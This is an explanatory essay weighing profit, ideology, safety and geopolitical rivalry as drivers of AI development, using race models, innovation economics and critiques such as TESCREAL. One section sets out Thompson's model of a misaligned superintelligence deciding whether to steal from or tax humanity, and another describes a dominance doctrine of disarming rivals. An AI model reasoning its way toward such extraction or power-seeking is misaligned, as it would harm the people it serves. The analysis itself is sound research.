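# What explains the direction of AI development: profit, ideology or safety concerns

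## The question and the four explanations

The direction of AI development is the sum of the choices that companies, governments and researchers make about which systems to build, how fast, for whom, on what terms to release them, and how much effort to put into making them safe. People disagree about what drives these choices. Some point to profit, some to the beliefs of founders and funders, some to fear of what AI could do, and others to rivalry between states, above all the United States and China. The answer matters in practice because a tax or a liability rule should change the behaviour of a company driven by profit much more than that of a company whose leaders would build the same thing at a loss.

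### Basic terms and a short history

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by hand. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text, which enables it to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models of their time, need a great many expensive chips for this, so money plays a part in all four explanations,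 including those that emphasise other motives.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though companies define it differently. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), Google compares AI with humans at "most cognitive tasks", while OpenAI compares them at "most economically valuable work". The paper also describes leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Microsoft was to lose its claim on OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the definition had financial consequences. Fletcher and Khan note that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a model can do.

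Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Google bought it four years later. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, they did so largely to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis. In 2021, a group that had left OpenAI, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI became a mass-market product. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts third-quarter 2026 revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, and sees Google and Anthropic pulling ahead of the rest. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion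 of shares to the public that November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### One direction, several choices

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote that "technology does not have a preordained direction". In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans singles out this passage as their most important claim. If they are right, the direction of AI development depends on real choices, which need explaining.

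Developers can aim at general systems or narrow ones. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that pursuing a goal as contested as AGI weakens researchers' ability to choose good goals. They urge researchers to name specific engineering and social aims instead.

Developers can also build tools that replace workers or tools that assist them. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical products for an airline's repair shop. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through the job, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. The other analyzes photographs and diagnostic data, suggests tests to a trained mechanic and generates practice cases, like a flight simulator for pilots. Both might cut the airline's costs, but the mechanic's training loses its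 value with the first product and becomes more valuable with the second.

Direction also includes how companies release their models. A company can keep a model closed and sell access, or publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run it (an open-weight model). Fletcher and Khan treat these as separate paths of development, along with another for specialised and national models. Even close rivals choose different customers. According to Pejic, OpenAI put consumers first, while Anthropic now takes 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. The remaining aspects of direction are speed and safety effort. Safety effort is partly a commercial matter too, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that a firm's business model can raise or lower its users' demand for safety.

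An explanation can fit one of these choices well and another badly. DeepMind and OpenAI aimed at general intelligence years before they had much to sell. Profit explains that only if investors were betting on a very distant payoff. It explains the current competition for business customers far better, but not why two companies that both wanted revenue pursued different buyers.

### The explanations and what they predict

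On the profit explanation, expected revenue, investors' demands and competition for markets determine what AI companies build. A company that wants to train its next model has to show investors either sales or a believable path to them, so it builds what large customers will buy. Tech Policy Press' *Discourse about the AI race is devolving into clash of civilizations nonsense* argues that profit is what "truly" drives the supposed arms race. Acemoglu and colleagues start from bargaining power: workers with scarce knowledge can bargain for a share of the profits, while workers who are easy to replace cannot. Managers may therefore buy automation even where it lowers total output, as long as shareholders end up with more. Developers build what managers buy, and start-ups build what fits the big firms' platforms. The evidence that AI development favors automation in this way is thin, as Acemoglu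 and colleagues admit; they have no authoritative estimates and rely on anecdote. Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, objects that their paper never clearly defines "pro-worker", and without a clear definition the tendency would be hard to measure.

The ideological explanation starts from shared beliefs about intelligence, progress or humanity's future. Founders wanted AGI before anybody knew who would pay for it, recruited people with the same ambition and raised money from sympathetic backers. Some critics group these beliefs under the label TESCREAL. Acemoglu and colleagues also support this explanation. Besides incentives, they blame an "ideological vision" that treats building machines superior to humans as the field's highest pursuit, and they think it affects where firms and funding agencies direct research. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) looks for the ideology in the wording of a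 2024 essay by Altman. One long sentence in the essay goes from melted sand to computer chips to AI, and its subject is a "we" that includes all of humanity. The essay also reduces decades of disputed methods and huge investments to three words, "deep learning worked". A reader could easily conclude that nobody chose anything. The wording is good evidence of how Altman presents AI, but it doesn't show whether the belief influences OpenAI's decisions.

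The safety explanation holds that fear of accidents, misuse or loss of control drives the direction of AI development. This fear can lead a company to test, delay and withhold its systems, but it can also lead people to build quickly, on the reasoning that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway and careful developers had better get there first. The labs are the main defenders of this account of their behaviour. Part of the early support for safety work came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from 2023, remarked that many researchers who warn of catastrophe were going "full steam ahead" with AI themselves. That behaviour is consistent with the argument for building first, though to a sceptic the argument looks like an excuse.

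The security explanation holds that military need and rivalry between states drive the direction of AI development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument behind it, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this argument, AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, so the leader's progress speeds up and any gap widens. The leader uses that advantage to develop new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks, until it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who says a lead of "mere months could be decisive", and Dario Amodei on turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. The doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it has built; people who doubt this tend to expect the same race to end in human extinction. Governments can act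 without accepting every step of the argument. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an American order of 2 June 2026 that asked companies to submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release, and a directive three days later that told agencies to drop AI suppliers who limit how the government uses their products.

The table sets out what each explanation should lead us to expect if it were the main driver of a given choice.

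| Choice | Profit | Ideology | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General or narrow | General only while it outsells specialised tools | General, even at a lasting loss | General if leading requires it, without the most dangerous skills | Whatever gives a military or intelligence edge |
| Replace or assist workers | Whichever buyers pay more for | Replace, since AGI would do most human work | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
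| Speed | Slows when capital dries up or sales disappoint | Holds up through bad years | Slows after alarming test results, even if rivals carry on | Follows the rival state's progress |
| Release | Closed where access is the product, open where the firm earns elsewhere | Follows the creed, which may favour openness or secrecy | Delay or narrow access for dangerous models | The state decides who gets access |
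| Customers | The best payers | Anyone whose money keeps the research going | No sales for dangerous uses, however lucrative | Own government and allies first |
| Safety effort | As much as buyers, courts and regulators demand | Goes to the dangers the belief singles out | Grows with capability, including work no buyer sees | Goes to theft, hacking and weapons |

Under some conditions, the four explanations make nearly the same predictions. When capital is plentiful, test results are reassuring and China is catching up, they all predict that American labs will build fast.

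### Motive, survival and decision

Many arguments about AI companies mix up three questions: what the founders wanted, what allowed their organisations to survive, and what determines a particular product or release. The answers can differ for the same company.

OpenAI's founders, for example, wanted to beat Google to AGI and promised to benefit humanity, a mixture of ideology, safety and rivalry. The company has since depended on capital to survive. Pejic writes that at the frontier cash often translates directly into better models, and that until Anthropic's share sale, a single bad market could have made either company fall behind. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request, as Chatham House notes. Someone who tried to predict that decision from the founding promises, or to infer the promises from the decision, would probably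 get it wrong.

Competition can shape AI development whatever the developers' motives. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) borrows the political scientist Allan Dafoe's idea of "military–economic adaptationism", which holds that under rivalry, groups that adopt technologies which add to their power survive and expand, while groups that refuse lose influence or disappear. Eventually the remaining groups all look power-hungry, whatever their members hoped for. The commercial counterpart is selection by funding, in which only organisations that attract capital stay at the frontier. If either mechanism is strong, sincere founders make less difference than both their admirers and their critics suppose, though they can still make some where several strategies would attract enough money.

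Individual decisions can also come from outside the company. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an emergency US export control directive in mid-2026 barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for every user, a decision that its founders' motives would not have predicted.

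### Reading motives from acts

Even where the company does decide, its motive is hard to identify. A lab that wants to lead for safety's sake and one that wants to lead for money both raise capital, hire the best researchers they can and build quickly. They also make similar statements. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, opened his US Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), by saying that the company builds reliable and steerable AI, has become the fourth-most valuable private company in the world, and serves US government agencies. That description covers safety, money and security, and all of it may be sincere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds security language throughout the submissions that major AI companies sent to the US government about its AI plan, and argues that this language makes a nearly irresistible case against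 regulation. A company with purely commercial aims would therefore have strong reason to use it.

One way to test the rival explanations is to look at decisions where they predict different choices. Axios reports that Anthropic wanted to restrict military use of its models, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and competitors accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected. Short-term profit and national security were both reasons to sign, so the refusal is evidence for the safety explanation at Anthropic, and the competitors' acceptance is evidence against it at their companies. The refusal is limited evidence, since it might also please staff and business customers and eventually make up for the lost income.

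A second method, the study of costly signals, addresses that doubt. A costly signal is an act that reveals a motive because someone without the motive would not find the act worth its cost. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that actors who care little want to look as if they care a lot, so observers should believe only acts that are too costly to fake. Let *c* be what an act of caution costs a company, *r* the gain in reputation and later sales from looking careful, and *v* the value that a truly careful company puts on the caution itself. The careful company acts if *r* + *v* > *c*, while a company that only wants the reputation acts if *r* > *c*. Observers can therefore use the act to tell the two apart only when *r* < *c* < *r* + *v*. If the publicity was worth more than the act cost, even a large sacrifice does not show which kind of company made it.

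Disputes about motive are often disputes about *r*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave access only to selected partners. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* presents this as caution that gives defenders time to prepare before others have the same capability. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), an industry insider calls Anthropic's warnings hype that helps it corner the market. The company gave up sales of its best product on the first reading, but gained unmatched advertising on the second. Outsiders can't directly measure the lost sales or the value of the advertising.

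Promises need slightly different treatment because a company gives up little when it makes one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal by what the sender would lose by backing down, and sorts such signals by when the costs arise. Public commitments expose a company to losses later if it breaks them. Spending on test facilities is a sunk cost, which the company bears at the start and can't recover. Continuing verification has recurring costs, and work on more interpretable models costs money up front that the company may later earn back. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It is a public commitment, so it is only as strong a signal as the penalty for breaking it, which depends on whether anyone notices and cares.

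Even a very expensive signal may be useful evidence on only one of the questions. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they plan to give away 80% of their equity, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values at $112 billion at the offering price. Once they have transferred the shares, that will be strong evidence that personal wealth was not their main aim. It will be much weaker evidence about which models the company will release and when, because people who plan to give away their shares still have a reason to want them to be worth more.

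## Economic models of innovation and racing

Economists usually set motives aside and work out what any developer would do under given incentives. Their models are a useful check on the rival explanations, because if incentives alone would lead almost anyone to the same choices as AI companies, the founders' beliefs matter less. Models of innovation deal mostly with what developers build, and models of racing with how fast and how carefully they build it.

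### Where inventors expect to earn more

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) models inventors who choose between two kinds of technology, each of which makes a different input to production more useful. The inputs might be skilled labour, unskilled labour or machinery. Inventors choose whichever technology will earn them more. Goods that need a scarce input sell at a higher price, which favours inventions for scarce inputs (the price effect). But an invention for an abundant input has more potential users, which favours inventions for abundant inputs (the market size effect).

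The balance between the two effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers swap one factor for the other when relative prices change. Acemoglu (2016), in *Directed Technological Change*, uses skilled workers (*H*) and unskilled workers (*L*) as the example. With existing technology held fixed, the relative profit from inventing for skilled workers is proportional to (*H*/*L*) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers doubles, this relative profit rises by about 41% when σ is 2 and halves when σ is 0.5.

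On this theory, a profit-minded developer has an obvious reason to aim at AGI. A system that could do most cognitive work would have a larger market than any specialised tool, and it would be priced against professional salaries, which are high. But inventors respond to the market they expect, and in 2010 or 2015 nobody could measure the market for AGI. Two founders with the same profit motive would have made opposite choices if one thought AGI was near and expected an enormous market, while the other thought it impossible and expected none. So even in a purely commercial model, the direction of development depends heavily on developers' beliefs, at least for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

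Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo applied this way of thinking to AI in a paper that IZA's *The wrong kind of AI?* (2019) summarises. They treat production as a set of tasks. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, while other innovations bring labour back by creating new tasks in which people have an advantage. They worry that AI developers put too much effort into automation and too little into new tasks. According to Somers, in *Are we encouraging the wrong AI?*, they don't expect work to end any time soon, but they do expect labour's share of income to keep falling.

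Acemoglu and Restrepo put part of the blame on taxes. The United States levies payroll taxes on employment and subsidises equipment through tax credits and fast write-offs. Suppose a worker would do a job for $100 in wages and a machine would do it for $110. Without taxes or tax breaks, the firm keeps the worker. With a 15% payroll tax and a tax break worth 10% of the machine's price, the worker costs $115 and the machine $99. The firm automates even though the machine uses more resources, and developers have a larger market for automation than they otherwise would.

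This argument fits robots better than chatbots. A business that subscribes to an AI model can deduct the fee at once, just as it deducts wages, so fast write-offs give it no extra reason to prefer the model to a worker, though the payroll tax still does. The write-offs mainly help the companies that buy chips and build data centres, which makes all kinds of AI cheaper, including AI that assists workers.

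### Does AI development lean towards automation?

Patents give some support to Acemoglu and Restrepo. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) examined whether AI patents follow principles of automation or augmentation, meaning help for a worker who stays in charge of the task, and found that automation dominated. Patents that reinforce existing ways of working were disproportionately associated with predictable tasks that people perform alone. This evidence is relevant because patents reflect developers' own choices fairly closely, but the comparison is based on the type of task. A predictable, solitary task is easy to automate, yet a tool for it may still be used by the person who previously did the task unaided.

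Data on how people use AI seem to conflict. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) classified 3,364 interaction patterns from an index that Anthropic compiles and found 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation. Anthropic (2025) reported that the share of conversations in which users simply hand over a task had risen from 27% in late 2024 to 39%, and that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Much of the gap arises because *The AI Skills Shift* counts feedback loops, in which a person keeps returning results to the model for correction, as augmentation, while Anthropic counts them as automation. These loops make up 32.5% of the total in *The AI Skills Shift*, so reclassifying them would raise its automation share to 53.8%. Both sources describe how customers use a general-purpose product, and the same model can draft a report for one person and teach another to write it.

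In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a firm decides whether a machine or a worker does a task. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) starts instead from workers who adopt AI tools on their own initiative, often without any decision by the firm. Supervising a tool takes time and attention. Suppose a lawyer who did nothing else could draft four pages an hour, and a tool produces six pages for each hour of supervision. The lawyer still won't use it if an hour of the usual mix of research, drafting and client meetings is worth more than six pages. Workers adopt tools that supply what their particular job is short of, and they often use them only part of the time.

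If Koren and colleagues are right about who decides, the market for assistance is larger than the automation story implies, and profit could push developers towards it. But they take the tool's design as given, noting only that it may respond to market incentives. The older models have a related gap. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) observes that economists treat the direction of innovation as an aggregate response to factor prices or policy and seldom look at benchmarks, leaderboards and publication norms. A researcher who wants to top a leaderboard that scores models working alone will build a model that works well alone, even if no one has estimated the demand for it.

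### The race to the precipice

Directed technical change explains little about speed or caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses both with a simple model of a race in which teams give up caution because another team might win. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

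A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *d* be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. The most it can expect from winning is therefore about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Overtaking pays only if

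*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing the race. When its lead *d* is smaller than *e*, that level is *s* = *d*/*e*. With a larger lead, it can choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for any number of teams, with *d* as the gap between the top two.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses *s* = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would be about 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, although neither team has become less competent.

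This is the safest of several stable outcomes. If the follower has already cut its safety to zero without good reason, the leader has to lower its own safety to *s* = *d* to stay ahead, which in the first example means 0.2 instead of 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach equilibrium by reducing safety a little at a time in response to each other. Teams that start from total safety would then stop at *d*/*e*.

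They also worked out the average risk of disaster when capabilities are random. The percentages in the table follow from their formulas and assume that every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
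| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in this model, as expected. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble on catching up. Public benchmarks and frequent AI releases move the industry towards the right-hand column, where teams know each other's capabilities. But in practice companies also learn from each other's safety failures, which the race model leaves out.

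A more basic objection concerns the score *c* − *s*, in which every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. An unreliable coding agent, for example, is hard to sell and not much use for building the next model. If the commenter is right, *s* has a minimum, and competition removes only the precautions above it. Those would include expensive tests for the rare dangers that the safety explanation is mostly about.

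The model does not specify the source of enmity. A company may have a high *e* because a rival's win would cost it the market, because it thinks the rival would give AI the wrong values, or because the rival is Chinese. The leader's safety is *d*/*e* in each case. Race dynamics alone therefore do not prove that profit drives AI development, or that fear of China does, and either claim needs separate evidence. The source of enmity still matters for policy, since profit-sharing could lower *e* when the motive is commercial but would do little for a team that fears the rival's values.

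### Why fear of catastrophe may not slow a race

It seems natural that a big enough danger would make everybody stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. Two players can deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and produces value *V*, of which the player who didn't deploy receives a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. The payoffs are

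leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player chooses between them. The resulting rule is to deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

With π = 0.5, *I* = 1, *D* = 10 and *S* = 0 (winner takes all), each player will deploy once *V* passes 2. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when *V* is above 12, and for the two players together only above 22. Tan calls the gap between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". At *V* = 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5, so each would rather lead, even though both would get 0 if nobody deployed. If *D* rises to 100, the players still deploy once *V* passes 2, but the leader's break-even point rises to 102, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

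The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the other will certainly deploy, with the same odds of disaster. If the other instead deploys with probability *q*, and *S* = 0, the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*)/π. The size of the catastrophe, *D*, therefore matters whenever *q* is below 1. In the example, the threshold is 2 when *q* is 1 but 7 when *q* is 0.5, so at *V* = 6 both players would now wait.

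Tan reports a model from the research organisation RAND, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), that gives the opposite result for roughly this reason. In that model, the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that each side assumes the other will accelerate. The second point is a claim about what American and Chinese leaders, or the heads of rival labs, expect from each other, which can't be established with a mathematical model.

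The suicide region also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. Several companies now earn billions from competing models, so *S* is currently well above zero. Tan's claim is about AGI, which is supposed to be different because the first system would give its owner a decisive advantage in every field. If it would not, the suicide region would be narrower or absent, since there is no reason to hurry at *S* = 0.5.

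Tan's version of the argument for building first is particularly relevant to the safety explanation. If a player believes that its own AGI would be aligned with probability π₁ and the rival's only with probability π₂, leading has an extra value of *D*(π₁ − π₂), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a lab puts these probabilities at 0.6 and 0.5 and *D* is 10, the premium is 1. This equals the cost of deployment, so the lab would deploy AGI of any positive value. In this case, fear speeds up the race, and the players who are most afraid have the strongest reason to hurry.

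The formula also works for a lab that is right about its rival, although sceptics may read it as a diagnosis of self-deception. If the rival really will deploy and is more careless, deploying first lowers the risk. But both labs can believe this about each other, and at most one can be correct. A sincere safety motive and a purely competitive one then lead to the same early deployment.

Tan expects "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable accidents, to do little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. One option is a bond that the leader forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The bond would have to equal 2*D* to remove the problem completely, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller bond would still help. Another option is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 45% would raise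 the threshold to the socially best level of 22.

### How bad would losing control be?

Both race models assume that a misaligned AI means disaster. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions this assumption with tools economists developed to study bandits and autocrats. The paper accepts that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might care nothing for people and want their resources, then works out when it would still hold back.

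If governments can punish theft cheaply enough, the AI trades instead of stealing. If they can't, but people can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only part of what they produce, because taking everything would drive them away. An AI with no rivals resembles a dictator who expects to rule for a long time and so taxes people without ruining them. Suppose stealing everything yields 10 now and 2 in every later period, while taxation yields 6 in every period. The AI then prefers to tax if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Thompson thinks that an AI with no natural lifespan would be patient enough. Even an AI that gets only one chance to take something can't steal goods that people haven't made yet, so it may have to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI faces no sanctions, people can't leave and the AI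 is impatient.

The weak point is the assumption that people have something worth taxing. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even if the AI is better at everything, it gains by leaving simple work to humans because its time is worth more elsewhere. That ensures some gain from trade, but the gain may be worth less than the land and energy that keep people alive. Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't need human output and suggests that people might pay it to limit the damage it does, though it's not obvious what they would pay with.

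If developers come to believe something like this, the model of Armstrong and colleagues implies that they become more likely to lose control. Suppose a disaster has the value *b* instead of 0, with *b* below 1 − *e* so that a rival's success is still preferable. Repeating the derivation gives the leader's safety as *s* = *d*(1 − *b*)/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, raising *b* from 0 to 0.25 lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.3. Fear of disaster therefore restrains the teams in this model, whereas it has no effect in Tan's basic model. This is because a follower in the older model has to take greater risks than the leader to overtake, while in Tan's model the odds of disaster are the same whoever deploys.

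### Selection by funding

So far the developers' own preferences have mattered, if only through *e* or *D*, but the argument for selection by funding largely does without them. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "Only Profit-Maximizers Stay At The Frontier". Training frontier models costs more than founders can pay, so labs depend on investors and on the companies that supply computing power. These backers have to justify enormous spending, and they can take their money to a competitor. A lab that keeps a profitable model off the market for the public's sake is a worse investment than one that sells it, so it eventually changes its behaviour or loses its funding. The companies left at the frontier therefore act like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders intended. The post concludes that people should put less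 hope in the labs' internal governance and scrutinise their policy work more closely.

Most of these steps are hard to dispute, but they don't justify so strong a conclusion. Backers need a sufficient return, which may be well below the highest possible one. Suppose a lab could earn a return of *y*, its backers require *r*, and it gives up a fraction *x* of its potential return for the sake of caution. It keeps its funding as long as *y*(1 − *x*) is at least *r*, so it can give up at most 1 − *r*/*y*. If backers require 15%, a lab that could earn 30% can give up half its return, while a lab that could earn 16% can give up only about 6% of it.

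How strongly selection constrains a lab therefore depends on market conditions. When capital is plentiful and a lab is well ahead, its leaders are free to pursue other goals, such as safety, a vision of the future or their own fame. When capital is scarce and a rival offers nearly the same product, backers will compare the two, *r* rises towards the best return on offer, and the leaders lose that freedom. Similarly, in the race model, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. The strong claim is closest to the truth for a lab that has fallen behind and needs money soon.

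The strong version of the argument has had at least one partial test, when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms. If that version were right, investors should have been wary of a company that refuses customers on principle, but they bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares that same year. The lost contracts may have been small next to the company's other sales, so the episode shows that a frontier lab can refuse some business on principle and still attract investors, but not how much business it could refuse.

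Investors also have to guess at future profits. A lab that loses money for years survives by persuading backers that large profits will come, and backers who already believe in AGI are easier to persuade. Selection in that period favours companies with a convincing story about the future, which fits the ideological explanation at least as well as the profit explanation. The argument also doesn't cover everyone at the frontier. Google could pay for AI research out of its advertising income, and states that don't answer to private investors have joined technological races too.

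### Parameters that nobody has measured

Economic theory shows that we can't infer from a race that the racers are greedy, or from a lab's haste that its fear is fake. To say which motive matters most, researchers would have to estimate the models' key parameters, and those estimates are missing. Tan acknowledges that *D* and π are unobservable in practice. Armstrong and colleagues put safety on a scale from 0 to 1 and draw capability at random between 0 and a maximum that they vary, but they don't estimate either for any real team.

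Even with good measurements of behaviour, an outsider who sees a fairly careless lab can't tell whether it hates the thought of losing or is only just ahead. In the model, a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5 produces a safety level of 0.4, and so does a lead of 0.4 with enmity of 1. Watching the same lab over time would help, because each extra unit of lead adds 1/*e* units of safety, where *e* is enmity. The more careful a lab becomes as it pulls ahead, the lower its enmity.

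That would still give only the total. To separate money, belief and national rivalry, researchers would need events that change only one of them. A binding agreement to share profits would lower the commercial part of enmity. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would lower the national part, and a change of leadership at a rival lab might lower the fear of its values. If safety effort rose after one kind of event but not the others, that would be good evidence that the corresponding motive had been holding it down.

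## Writings, networks and early funding: the case that beliefs steer AI

Economic models can't show what AI founders wanted, but some founders put their views in writing before there was any money in the field. Someone who argued for building AGI when nobody would pay for it can't have got the idea from customers. Historians and critics who think beliefs steer AI therefore look for recurring ideas in early texts, follow the people who carried them from one organisation to another, and ask who paid. But a text shows only what its author was willing to say in public. Two people who worked in the same office could have influenced each other, but that doesn't prove they did. Donations are harder to fake, but a donor can have several reasons for giving.

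### The Californian ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron wrote the best-known early version of the argument, *The Californian Ideology* (1995), for the magazine Mute. They described a belief system from the American West Coast that combined the hippies' hopes of personal liberation with a faith in free markets. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, trace this contradictory mixture to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. Someone who expects computers to free everybody anyway doesn't have to choose between personal liberation and free markets.

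Barbrook and Cameron also attacked the cult of the dot-com entrepreneur and pointed out that public money had paid for much of the early internet. According to *The Internet Revolution*, a later book built around the essay, Silicon Valley's boosters dismissed them as "looney lefties". Barbrook discusses the essay's debt to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023). Marx and Engels held that the ruling ideas of a period express the interests of the people who rule. In that tradition, ideology supports the profit motive rather than competing with it, by making the pursuit of profit look natural and good for everyone.

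Altman's remark that "deep learning worked" clearly reflects the determinism of the Californian ideology. But that ideology explains attitudes to technology and regulation much better than it explains the pursuit of AGI, since dot-com entrepreneurs with the same outlook built browsers and online shops.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres use *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, to ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they point to a bundle of seven movements whose initials spell TESCREAL.

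| Movement | What its supporters believe |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind |
| Extropianism | An early, mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism that hopes for endless progress and much longer lives |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will become so intelligent that they abruptly transform the world, and people should help that to go well |
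| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans should merge with machines, upload their minds and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | In this context, the community around the forum LessWrong, which tries to reason with fewer errors and discusses AI risk at length |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Protecting the vast number of people who may live in the far future is a central moral duty |

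Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent British eugenicist. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements overlap in their founders and vision of the future, so critics should treat them as a group. Believers see AGI as the means to that future, which gives them a reason to build it, and some of them are very rich. They conclude that attitudes such as racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps developers evade accountability. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which it is possible to develop safety protocols.

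The personal links are the best-supported part of the argument. Ben Goertzel, for example, helped coin the term AGI and also wrote a cosmist manifesto. But Globaia, which publishes simplified definitions of the seven terms, cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. An engineer can work on a language model for years without having an opinion about colonising space, so the argument is mostly about founders and funders.

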